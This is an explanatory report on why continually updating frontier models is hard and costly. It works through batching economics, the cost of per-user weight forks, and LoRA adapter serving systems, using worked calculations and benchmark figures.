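# Engineering and cost barriers to serving continually updated frontier models

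## What would it mean for a released model to keep learning?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, after another. It calculates each prediction using a very large set of numbers called weights. These control how strongly each unit of the network influences the next, and they hold everything the model has learned about language, code and the world. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article from the AI news outlet Transformer, gives an estimate of about a trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

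Training is the process that sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. Then it moves each weight a small step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this update over trillions of tokens of general text. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further from its existing weights on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. A company can also use it to teach a model the language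 of a field such as tax law. Most proposals for updating a model after release are forms of fine-tuning.

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The model that the public uses is a checkpoint the developer chose to release. Running it to answer people's requests is called inference. Ordinary inference reads the weights without changing them, so a conversation with a chatbot, however long, has no effect on them.

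### The release cycle

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces the usual life of a model to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing ensures that users receive the same model that evaluators tested, so the test results stay valid until the developer replaces it. Developers collect feedback while a model is in service, but they use it to train the next version, which goes through the same steps.

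According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name that a customer can call refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated version ships under a new name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists dated snapshots and their shutdown dates. The GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025, for instance, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. Replacements arrive faster than that. The technical overview *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the provider's update cycle at weeks to months.

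A product's behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic notes that the software around a model, such as the router that directs requests and the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, changes from time to time and can cause small differences in output. A user who thinks an assistant has improved overnight may be noticing one of these changes.

Suppose a developer uses a coding assistant every day on a project that handles file paths with the Python library pathlib, but the assistant keeps using an older module, os.path. When the developer corrects it, the assistant uses pathlib for the rest of the session because the correction is in the conversation. In a new session the next morning, it uses os.path again. Even after a hundred corrections, the assistant's first guess is the same because its weights haven't changed since release.

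Continual learning would change that by repeatedly updating a model's weights from new experience while preserving what it already knew. Most of the difficulty is in preserving that knowledge, because training a model on a hundred corrections is easy if it doesn't matter what else it forgets. In early 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that researchers had not yet made the technique robust enough for frontier models, the most capable general models of the day.

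Some researchers define continual learning more broadly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it as increasing a model's competence as the world changes, and counts editing a prompt or using an external memory. That definition is reasonable for assessing how well a product adapts, but the engineering barriers to updating a released model arise only in the narrower sense, in which the weights change.

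A released model can keep learning without its weights changing in the middle of a conversation. The Oxford account describes the extreme case, a hypothetical assistant whose weights change with every accepted or rejected suggestion. A developer could instead collect a day's or a week's interactions, train on them in one batch and release the updated model. "Routine" updating covers that whole range, and most of the working systems update in batches.

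### What products call memory

Many assistants already seem to remember their users because memory features add text to the model's context window, the span of tokens it can process at once. Everything the model can take into account while answering has to fit in that window, and these features differ in how they select what goes there.

The simplest method is to save notes. The product stores facts about the user in a database and inserts the relevant ones when a conversation begins. Transformer describes the memory of Anthropic's Claude this way, as a store that the model reads much like an attached file. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does something similar with documents, using a search step to find passages relevant to the request and add them to the prompt. Developers have also lengthened the context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly two million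 tokens, or about 25 novels. When a long window fills up, coding assistants use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary.

For the developer in the example, a saved note reading "use pathlib" would probably fix the problem cheaply. Notes are also easy to undo. Someone can delete a retrieved document that turns out to be harmful, but there is no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes the same trade-off: training on new material integrates it into the model but accumulates changes that are hard to reverse, while retrieval is selective and reversible but leaves the knowledge outside the model.

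One reason to update the weights is cost. The model has to process text in the context window again on every query, which adds little work for a few lines of preferences but a lot for years of a team's decisions. *User as Engram* (2026) classifies personal-memory methods by whether they add this work and whether storing one fact disturbs the rest of the model. Retrieval and notes leave the model undisturbed but add tokens to every query, while fine-tuning for one user adds no tokens at query time but alters the model's behaviour globally.

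Text also gets lost. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each and wrote 1,146 questions about their contents, which they asked under two conditions. In one, they first put each conversation through three rounds of compaction. Each round shortened the text to about a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. In the other, they first had a language model extract the facts worth keeping, turned each fact into about twenty short practice dialogues, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on those dialogues.

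| What the model had to go on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% |
| Summary after three rounds of compaction, plus the latest work | 36.8% |
| Fine-tuned weights, no text | 80.4% |
| The full original conversation | 90.1% |

Fine-tuning did far better than repeated summaries, but worse than giving the model the original text to read. The model had only seven billion weights, and the conversations were synthetic. A retrieval system that could look up the original sentence would also have been harder to beat than a summary of a summary. The result is best read as evidence against compaction and a sign that weights can hold this kind of detail.

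Text-based adaptation can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adapted an eight-billion-weight model to three unrelated tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. A method that rewrites the model's prompt improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Only one of the eight methods compared, a form of fine-tuning in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

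Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, offer a precise way of saying what a good weight update should achieve, and it ties the two kinds of memory together. They start from the improvement that a piece of text brings about while the model can see it, and ask how much of that improvement survives once the text is gone:

consolidation rate = (score after the update, without the text − score before, without the text) ÷ (score before, with the text − score before, without the text)

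Suppose the coding assistant uses pathlib in 20% of cases without a note and in 90% when a note tells it to. After an update, it uses pathlib in 76% of cases without the note. The update raised usage by 56 percentage points, compared with 70 for the note, so the consolidation rate is 56 ÷ 70, or 80%. The companion measure, the retention rate, is the score after the update on everything that should not have changed, divided by the same score before it. If the assistant's score on unrelated coding tests falls from 80 to 78, retention is 97.5%. Every update in a routine has to do well on both measures.

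### Three forms of updating

The measures above leave open whose model should change after the pathlib correction. Many programmers prefer os.path or work on older code that depends on it, so a lesson that is right for one project can be a nuisance in another. Other lessons apply to everyone. If a popular library renames a function in March, a model trained in January is wrong about it for all its users. Routine updating therefore comes in three forms, depending on who receives the new weights.

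A shared update is one new set of weights that replaces the old one for all users. Developers want it because a correction from any user can improve the product for everyone, and because it keeps the model's knowledge current. It is also the form closest to present practice, since it is the ordinary release cycle run much faster. The software company Cursor already does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

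With a version per organisation, a company, hospital or government department has its own weights. This appeals to developers because business customers will pay for a model trained on their procedures and vocabulary, provided competitors never benefit from the same data. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a service that trains models on a customer's documents and workflows inside the customer's own compliance boundary. Only staff who could see the underlying data can use the resulting models. Microsoft says that successful task completion in its own human-resources department rose from 13% to 87%, but the service also tunes instructions and supporting software, so the figure does not isolate the effect of new weights. The service began as a private preview in June, and Microsoft (2026) opened the preview to more customers on 18 November. The founders of one start-up want to go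 further and build a model that knows a company as well as an employee of several years does, according to the podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

OpenAI, however, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which lets developers make custom versions of its models. It closed to new customers in May 2026, and the remaining active customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

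A version per user applies the same idea to one person. Developers want it because users wouldn't have to keep correcting the same mistakes. This form would solve the pathlib problem most directly, but it is also the furthest from current practice, since the major platforms never update weights for individual users, as Dennis and colleagues observe. They propose that the assistant keep each day's corrections in its context window and that a nightly training run add them to the user's own weights.

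Either kind of separate version can be stored as a weight fork or an adapter. A weight fork is a complete copy of the model's weights, kept for one customer. An adapter is a much smaller set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The experiment by Dennis and colleagues used an adapter.

### What stands in the way

Five barriers separate these ideas from routine practice, and they do not fall equally on the three forms.

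Serving cost is the expense of keeping a set of weights loaded and ready to use. It rises most when each user has their own version, because providers keep prices down by running many people's requests through the same weights at once. An organisation with thousands of staff can spread the cost of its own version across them, and an update shared by all users hardly raises serving cost.

Update speed is how long a correction takes to reach the weights in service. In that time, someone has to collect the data, train on it, check the result and load it onto the servers. Update speed matters most for shared updates, where the model is full-size and every machine that serves it needs the new weights.

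Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when training on new material overwrites them. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. It can occur in all three forms, but the risk is greatest with shared updates, because each one builds on the last and any damage reaches every user. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, and the provider can remove the adapter.

Engineers test a new version for regressions, which are failures at things the old version did correctly. A shared update needs broad testing, but only once. Testing is most burdensome when each user has a separate version, because a million users with nightly updates would produce a million untested models every morning.

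Safety reviewers check whether a new version has gained dangerous abilities or become more willing to use them. Shared updates to frontier models would create the most work, because the most thorough reviews examine one major release at a time and would have to keep up with a model that changes weekly or daily. For versions made for organisations and individuals, the difficulty is deciding when a privately altered copy counts as a new model that needs review.

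## Why does a separate copy of the weights for each user cost so much?

The extra cost of a weight fork comes from moving weights inside the server, since the fork does the same arithmetic for each token as the shared model it came from. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has to fetch each weight from its memory before multiplying by it, and fetching takes far longer than multiplying. Providers spread out the cost of fetching by batching. The server collects the unfinished responses of many users, reads each weight once, and uses it to extend every response by one token. The batch size is the number of responses, or sequences, extended in one pass. Two customers can share a pass only if they use the same weights, so a customer with a private fork bears the full cost of reading its weights.

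### How large does a batch have to be?

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, derived an estimate on a blackboard in April 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* episode. It compares two times. One is the time a pass spends multiplying:

compute time = batch size × active parameters ÷ multiplications per second

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only a small fraction of such a model's parameters are active for each token.

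The other is the time a pass spends reading weights from memory:

reading time = total parameters ÷ parameters read per second

The formula leaves out batch size because the server reads each weight once, however many sequences use it. It includes total parameters because different tokens go to different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes how larger batches use more of the model, until the server may have to load nearly all of it.

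The chip reads and multiplies at the same time, so a pass lasts as long as the slower of the two. In a small batch, reading is slower and the arithmetic circuits sit idle much of the time, so another sequence adds almost nothing to the cost. In a very large batch, multiplying is slower and each new sequence costs its full share. The provider reaches the lowest cost per token, without making anyone wait longer than necessary, where the two times are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

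efficient batch size = (multiplications per second ÷ parameters read per second) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

The first bracket depends only on the chip and the second only on the model. Pope puts the first at about 300 for most GPUs, so the efficient batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. It therefore depends on the model's sparsity (how small a share of its parameters each token uses) but not on its size.

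The estimate leaves out the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the server doesn't have to recompute them. Each sequence has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the server must read per sequence. Long conversations therefore leave less memory bandwidth for reading the weights and raise the efficient batch size. Pope adds that operators usually run batches two or three times the calculated size because real hardware does not reach its rated speeds.

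### Where the 300 comes from

The figure can be reproduced from a current server's specifications. NVIDIA (2026) rates a machine with eight B200 chips at 72 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so the server can do 36 quadrillion multiplications per second. Its memory delivers 64 terabytes per second, and a 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the server can read 128 trillion weights per second. It can therefore do about 281 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight.

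Lower precision does not change the result much. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the same balance point for models without experts and keeps the number of bytes per weight in the formula. Halving the bytes per weight doubles the number of weights the memory can deliver, but it also roughly doubles the number of multiplications a chip can do. The B200 server's rating on 8-bit numbers is exactly half its 4-bit rating, so the ratio is again 281.

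Pope's other reason is that compute and memory bandwidth have both risen steeply from one generation to the next, which has kept the ratio "reasonably stable". Published specifications support a weaker version of this claim. In the table below, the figures for the older NVIDIA chips come from the *H100 white paper*, those for Google's TPU v5e from JAX's *All About Rooflines*, and those in the newest row from NVIDIA's specifications for its Rubin chip.

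| Chip | Precision of the weights | Multiplications per weight read |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 139 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 156 |
| TPU v5e | 16-bit | 240 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 333 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 281 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 456 |

The ratio doubled between the A100 and the H100, held steady through the B200, and is now rising again. It is about 300 for the chips that do most of the serving today, and private forks become less efficient as it rises.

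### The number for DeepSeek V3

Pope's example is DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pope recalled that it activates 32 of its 256 experts, a ratio of 8, and multiplied 300 by 8 to get about 2,400 sequences. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, later based an argument on this figure.

It is too low. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model activates 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs. Earlier in the same lecture, Pope said the model has about 700 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The formula requires these parameter counts, and their ratio is about 19.

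The figure is 19, rather than the 32 that 8 of 256 experts would suggest, because the router only chooses among experts, and the rest of the model runs for every token. The parameter counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) show this effect in a typical layer of 11.5 billion parameters. A token uses all 187 million parameters in the attention component, which relates the token to earlier ones, and about 396 million in its nine experts, for a total of about 585 million, or a twentieth of the layer.

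| Basis for the estimate | Total ÷ active | Efficient batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Pope's 32 of 256 experts | 8 | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek V3, rounded (700 billion and 37 billion) | 19 | 5,700 |
| DeepSeek V3, as published (671 billion and 37 billion) | 18 | 5,400 |
| A trillion parameters, 32 billion active | 31 | 9,400 |

The last row is roughly the design of Kimi K2, a family of open models from Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 uses fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek V3, so it needs less arithmetic, but it has to process almost twice as many sequences at once to run efficiently. Actual deployments run at this scale. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes tests of V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter successor to DeepSeek V3, with as many as 21,504 requests in progress at once.

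Developers with many users have good reason to keep making their models sparser. Pope cites older research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model without experts. The sparse model needs much more memory for a modest reduction in arithmetic, but a busy provider still benefits because it spreads the memory reads over its whole batch. Pope advises providers to continue until they run out of users, a limit that a private fork reaches very early because it serves only one.

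### What a batch of one costs

Serving one person alone costs about 300 times as much per token as serving a full batch with 5,400 places. For a batch of one, the server reads only the parameters that the token uses, so the time per token is the number of active parameters divided by the number of parameters the chip reads per second. In a full batch, the time per token is the number of active parameters divided by the number of multiplications the chip does per second. The active parameters cancel, so the penalty is the chip's ratio of multiplications per second to parameters read per second, which is about 300. The penalty would be 5,400 if the server had to read the entire model for that one token.

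Pope said that serving without batching can be a thousand times worse. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel's August 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, gives a more careful figure of "100x+" for the penalty for an individual.

Sparse models have another unpleasant property for small groups. The first few sequences added to a batch mostly wake up new experts, so they share less reading than one might expect. If DeepSeek V3's router picked experts evenly at random, the costs would fall like this:

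| Sequences at once | Share of the weights read per pass | Cost per token, compared with a full batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 300 times |
| 32 | 65% | 110 times |
| 100 | 96% | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 times |
| 5,400 | 100% | 1 |

Going from one user to 32 cuts the cost per token by less than a factor of three. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, which would make the overlap somewhat greater and the cost per token in the middle rows somewhat lower.

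These limits are calculated from rated speeds, and measured penalties are smaller. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for a single user on a server with eight H20 chips, against 4,670 per server with batching, a factor of only 17. However, the H20 has unusually little compute for its memory bandwidth, so serving one user leaves much less compute idle. In the same tests, extra compute did little for a single user. The newer B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak compute and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, but its best reported single-user speed was only 1.42 times as high.

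On more typical hardware, *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) found that raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, which requires smaller batches, cut each GPU's output roughly thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

Neither single-user serving nor large batches get near their theoretical limits. A B200 server could in principle read the active weights of GLM-5, another open mixture-of-experts model, about 1,500 times a second at 8-bit precision. The best conventional serving software that Shan and colleagues compared produced only 136 tokens per second for one user at that precision, largely because such software has to start and synchronise thousands of small programs on the chips. TileRT, a system that replaces them with one continuously running program, reached about 500. For large batches, vLLM, an open-source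 serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second for each H200 chip running DeepSeek, less than a tenth of what the chip's rated arithmetic speed would allow. The actual penalty for a batch of exactly one on recent chips is probably a factor of between 30 and 300, and Patel's figure is well within that range.

Speculative decoding narrows the gap. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. The check uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle, so speculative decoding helps most when the batch is small and can slow down a large one. The figure of 271 tokens per second on the H20 server already includes speculative decoding.

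The penalty also applies only to output. A model processes many prompt tokens in the same pass, so a single long document works like a batch. Someone who uses a private fork to read contracts and write short answers would lose much less than someone who uses it to write code all day.

Customers already pay extra for small batches. Patel noted that some coding assistants offer a fast mode that costs about six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributed the difference mainly to batch size.

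### The price of one idle fork

The discussion so far assumes a busy fork. A personal fork is idle most of the time, but keeping it in GPU memory still occupies chips that could be serving other users.

Take a fork the size of DeepSeek V3 with its weights stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each. It needs 671 gigabytes. Four B200 chips have 720 gigabytes between them, which leaves less than 50 for KV caches and everything else, so in practice the customer would want the full eight-chip server with 1,440. Pope and Erdil both assume a rent of $2 per GPU per hour. Erdil's figure was for the older H100, and newer chips may well cost more, but it will do for a rough price:

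8 chips × $2 × 730 hours = $11,680 a month

Running the fork on four chips would halve the cost but leave little memory for long conversations. Either way, it would cost hundreds of times the price of an individual's $20 subscription. A million such forks, each on its own server, would occupy eight million GPUs.

The alternative is to keep the fork in ordinary storage and load it when its owner sends a request. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical cloud price, storing 671 gigabytes would cost only about $13 a month. But loading the fork from storage that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would take 67 seconds, and the eight chips would cost about 30 cents while they sat idle. The owner would wait all that time for the first word. A normal pass through the model takes about 20 milliseconds, so the server could usually run more than 3,000 passes in the same time.

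If the owner then used the fork for an hour a day, it would cost about $500 a month, nearly all of it for the hours when the fork had the server to itself. Loading on demand cuts the price by a factor of more than 20, but it is still far more than most individuals can afford.

Much of that hour is also wasted, because the server sits idle while the owner reads and thinks. To avoid paying for this time, the provider would have to swap forks between responses, which requires keeping them in storage much faster than a disk. Servers increasingly have such storage. A rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has up to 54 terabytes of memory attached to its general-purpose processors, enough for about 80 forks of this size, and at its rated speed the link to the GPUs could move one across in well under a second. An owner who needed ten minutes of actual text generation a day would then use five server-hours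 a month, which would cost $80. Some professionals would pay that. But the figure excludes the cost of the extra memory and assumes that other customers fill every gap, even though people in one time zone tend to want their assistants at the same hours.

### Who could fill a batch alone?

DeepSeek's own service shows roughly how much traffic 5,400 simultaneous sequences represent. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, the service generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours in late February 2025, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each response. DeepSeek, then one of the most popular chatbots in the world, therefore had roughly 90,000 responses in progress at any moment, or about 17 efficient batches. In a similar estimate, Pope calculated that a batch of 2,000 sequences advancing some 64 times a second produces 128,000 tokens per second, about a thousandth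 of the worldwide Gemini traffic that Pope remembered Google announcing.

Whether a company can match this depends more on how its staff use the model than on how many staff it has. If a chat assistant generates text for each employee 2% of the time, the company needs 270,000 employees to keep 5,400 sequences going. If each employee instead runs five agents (programs in which the model works through a task with little supervision) and each agent generates text half of the time, about 2,200 employees are enough.

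Patel concludes that the economics of personalised weights "strongly favor big organizations" because a set of weights is efficient to serve only when thousands of sequences use it at once. A large company's employees and agents can supply that many sequences, but an individual cannot and would have to be served inefficiently, in a batch of one. Continual learning would therefore create economies of scale in serving models, as there already are in training them. Patel limits this conclusion to cases where what the model learns about a company requires full weight updates. If it fits into an adapter, many customers can share the base model's weights and most of this cost disappears.

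If the condition holds, the conclusion is right about individuals but too strict about organisations, because an organisation can afford its own fork without running it efficiently. A firm of 500 people that rents a whole server for its fork pays about $23 per employee per month, even if it never comes close to a full batch. It gets far fewer tokens for its money than DeepSeek does, but that will hardly matter if a model that knows the business saves each employee an hour a month. With 50 employees, the monthly cost is over $230 each, which is harder to justify. Larger firms do have an advantage, but it grows gradually and begins to matter well below the traffic that Patel's figure of 2,400 sequences implies.

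A single user can also avoid the penalty for a separate copy by running thousands of sequences at once, since batch size counts sequences rather than people. A researcher who sets 5,400 agents to work on the same problem, all running on the same fork, fills the batch alone. The fork could also learn during the task, since an update would reach every agent at once without affecting other customers. The researcher still has to pay for all those tokens. Shan, Quilici and Chen put the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on a rack of GB300 chips at $0.156 per million output tokens, at 50 tokens per second for each user. At that rate, 5,400 agents would cost about $150 an hour, or $110,000 for a continuous month. The exception therefore covers individuals with a company's budget and people who need thousands of agents for only a few hours.

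A model small enough to run on a laptop can have its own weights for its owner at little extra cost, because the laptop would otherwise be idle and, with only one user, there is no batching across users to give up. This doesn't help someone who wants a personal version of a frontier model.

### What would change the calculation

Better chips do not automatically help. A private fork needs more memory bandwidth per unit of compute, but Rubin provides less, with a compute-to-bandwidth ratio of 456. On Rubin, the efficient batch size for DeepSeek V3 rises from about 5,400 to more than 8,000. A fork's owner still benefits because each Rubin chip reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as a B200 does. Tokens from a private fork could therefore become cheaper, while tokens from the shared model fall in price even faster.

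Some specialised chips increase memory bandwidth by keeping the weights on the processor. The Cerebras CS-3 reads its on-chip memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 300 times the rate of the eight-chip B200 server. But that memory holds only 44 gigabytes, so a single fork of DeepSeek V3 would fill 16 of these machines. They would serve the fork's owner extremely fast, but leaving them idle would cost far more than leaving the B200 server idle.

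Patel's conclusion would be weaker if memory became both faster relative to compute and much cheaper per gigabyte, because a lone user pays for memory bandwidth while the fork is working and for memory capacity while it is idle. An idle fork uses little besides memory, and memory prices are currently rising. In the April discussion, Patel relayed an estimate that the largest cloud companies were spending half of their 2026 capital budgets on memory.

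## How can one server run many adapted versions at once?

An adapter avoids most of the cost of a private fork because the server can use one copy of the base model for everyone in the batch and apply each customer's small changes separately. Serving software has supported this since 2023. It works well when a moderate number of adapters share a conventional model, but less well when the model is very sparse or when millions of people each want their own version.

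### The arithmetic of an adapter

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If x is the list and W the matrix, the ordinary output is xW. Full fine-tuning would replace W with a new matrix of the same size. LoRA instead leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W:

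output = xW + xAB

The number of columns in A is the adapter's rank. Multiplying x by A squeezes the list down to that many numbers, and multiplying the result by B expands it again. In DeepSeek V3, the list that passes from layer to layer has 7,168 numbers. For a square matrix of that width, a rank-16 adapter is tiny:

W: 7,168 × 7,168 = 51,380,224 weights

A and B together: 16 × (7,168 + 7,168) = 229,376 weights

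The adapter has about 0.45% as many weights as the matrix it modifies. It also increases the number of multiplications by about 0.45%, provided the server computes xA first. Multiplying A by B first would produce a full-size matrix and lose the saving.

In exchange, the adapter can do less than full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter can shift the layer's output along only 16 of 7,168 directions. A higher rank allows more directions, but the adapter then needs proportionally more memory and compute. Most adapters in the systems described below have ranks between 8 and 128.

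### Merged and unmerged serving

A developer with only one adapted version can merge the adapter by adding AB to W and saving the result. The merged model has as many weights as the original and needs no extra computation per token, so Hu and colleagues recommended merging. But a merged model is a weight fork and costs as much to serve as any other.

Hu and colleagues also suggested switching between customers by subtracting one adapter from the weights and adding the next. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared merging adapters this way with keeping them separate from the weights. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU was underused during every switch and each batch could hold only one adapter's requests.

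Merging can also erase what the adapter learned if the base model stores its weights at low precision, as Tran and Yu explain in *EpiLoRA* (2026). An 8-bit or 4-bit format can represent only widely spaced values. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.004 rounds back to the original weight. An adapter made up mostly of such changes disappears when merged.

Merging still makes sense for a version with enough traffic to fill its own servers, and the hosting company Baseten merges adapters in a pipeline that updates a model every hour. For other versions, serving software leaves the adapter unmerged and computes xW + xAB, which equals x(W + AB). Suppose a batch contains two requests from a law firm and one from a hospital. The server reads W once and computes xW for all three. It then reads the law firm's A and B for two of the requests and the hospital's A and B for the third,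 adds each result to the matching output, and moves on to the next matrix. Apart from rounding, each customer gets the same output that a merged model would produce.

### The systems of 2023 and 2024

The hard part was doing the small calculations efficiently, because a server that handled one adapter at a time would run a long series of multiplications, each too small to use the GPU fully. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) solved this with a new kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. The kernel groups requests by adapter and processes all the groups in parallel. The server runs it once to multiply by the A matrices and again to multiply by the B matrices.

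On Llama 2 models, Punica produced 12 times as many tokens per second as existing systems and added about 2 milliseconds per token. The comparison favored Punica because the other systems could batch requests only if they used the same adapter, so they often processed one to three requests at a time while Punica processed 32. A comparison with vLLM running without adapters is a better test, because it shows how much adapters slow generation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Punica generated 1,044 tokens per second, only 8% fewer than vLLM. Punica's speed was about the same whether the 32 requests used one adapter or 32 different ones.

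The next problem was memory, because a GPU has to hold the base model, the KV caches of current conversations and the adapters they need. Caches grow as people talk and adapters come in different sizes, so loading and deleting them leaves gaps too small to reuse. S-LoRA puts caches and adapters in one memory pool, divided into pages of equal length. In the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, one token's entry in a layer's cache is as long as one column of A, so a rank-16 matrix fills the same number of pages as 16 tokens of cache. Either can use any free page. The server's much larger main memory stores every adapter. While one batch runs, S-LoRA checks the queue and fetches the adapters that the next batch will need.

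With this design, a single A100 GPU served 2,000 rank-8 adapters of a 7-billion-parameter model at 7.61 requests per second, compared with 8.05 for five adapters. Separately merged copies of the model served 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100. S-LoRA's speed levelled off at around 100 adapters because only the adapters in the current batch use GPU time, while the rest stay in main memory.

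LoRAX, from the start-up Predibase, applied similar ideas in a commercial product. Its launch post, hosted by Rubrik (2023), describes loading each adapter from storage when a request for it arrives, without holding up other requests. LoRAX also moves adapters between GPU memory, main memory and disk according to demand. Predibase used it to run a public website with 25 adapted versions of Mistral 7B on one A100. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that switching adapters added about 7 milliseconds per request when 100 simultaneous users drew on all 25. They reported no significant slowdown under realistic traffic, although in their figures requests from 50 simultaneous users took 12% longer on average with the adapters than without.

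The few milliseconds it takes to load an adapter can still add up. Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill, which cannot start on the GPU until the adapter arrives. In the software of the time, the other requests in the batch had to wait too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *CARASERVE*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model with 512 rank-64 adapters and found that these delays took up 10% of the average request's time at three requests per second and 20% at nine. CaraServe starts the adapter's share of the prefill on the server's CPUs, which can read the adapter from main memory immediately, and the GPU takes over once the adapter has loaded. In a test where every request needed an adapter that was not yet on the GPU, the wait for the first token was compared with the wait when every adapter was already loaded. It was more than five times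 as long with on-demand loading and 22% longer with CaraServe. CaraServe also completed requests up to 1.4 times as fast as S-LoRA.

Much of this is now standard. vLLM could not serve unmerged adapters when Punica and S-LoRA used it for comparison, but it has since added the feature.

### Mixed ranks and uneven demand

These systems mainly addressed what happens inside one server. A provider with a thousand adapters also has to decide which server should handle which adapter. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a careless choice can waste half the hardware. The paper studied a week of traffic from October 2025 at a large provider with more than a thousand adapters, which it calls Company X.

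Mixing adapters of different ranks in a batch is wasteful. Kernels that process many adapters together set up their work to suit the largest rank in the batch, so a customer with a small adapter gets slower service when batched with a large one. When the team served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter on the same copy of Llama 7B, the time within which 95% of the rank-8 customer's requests received a first token rose by 84%.

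The other source is demand. For one popular base model, five adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. Demand also shifted during the week, and requests for one of the top five surged near the end. Company X cannot simply send the overflow to idle servers elsewhere, because it trains adapters on customer data that has to stay within certain regions.

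The team's system, LoRAServe, recalculates the placement of every adapter at regular intervals. It first predicts how many tokens per second each adapter will need. Operators have already measured how many tokens per second a server can produce at each rank without breaking its latency limits, so LoRAServe can calculate how many servers the predicted demand requires. Suppose a server can produce 10,000 tokens per second at rank 8 and 5,000 at rank 128, and customers want 15,000 at rank 8 and 7,500 at rank 128. Each rank then needs one and a half servers. With four servers available, LoRAServe aims to load each to 75% and gives two to each rank.

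LoRAServe then packs the adapters into their servers, splitting a popular one across several if necessary. Leftover adapters go to servers that already handle high ranks, where they slow the fewest other adapters. Finally, LoRAServe matches the plan to the previous one as closely as possible, so that few adapters have to move. Each server keeps only its own adapters in main memory. A server that needs another adapter copies it from a different server over a fast network, which takes about as long as loading it from local main memory.

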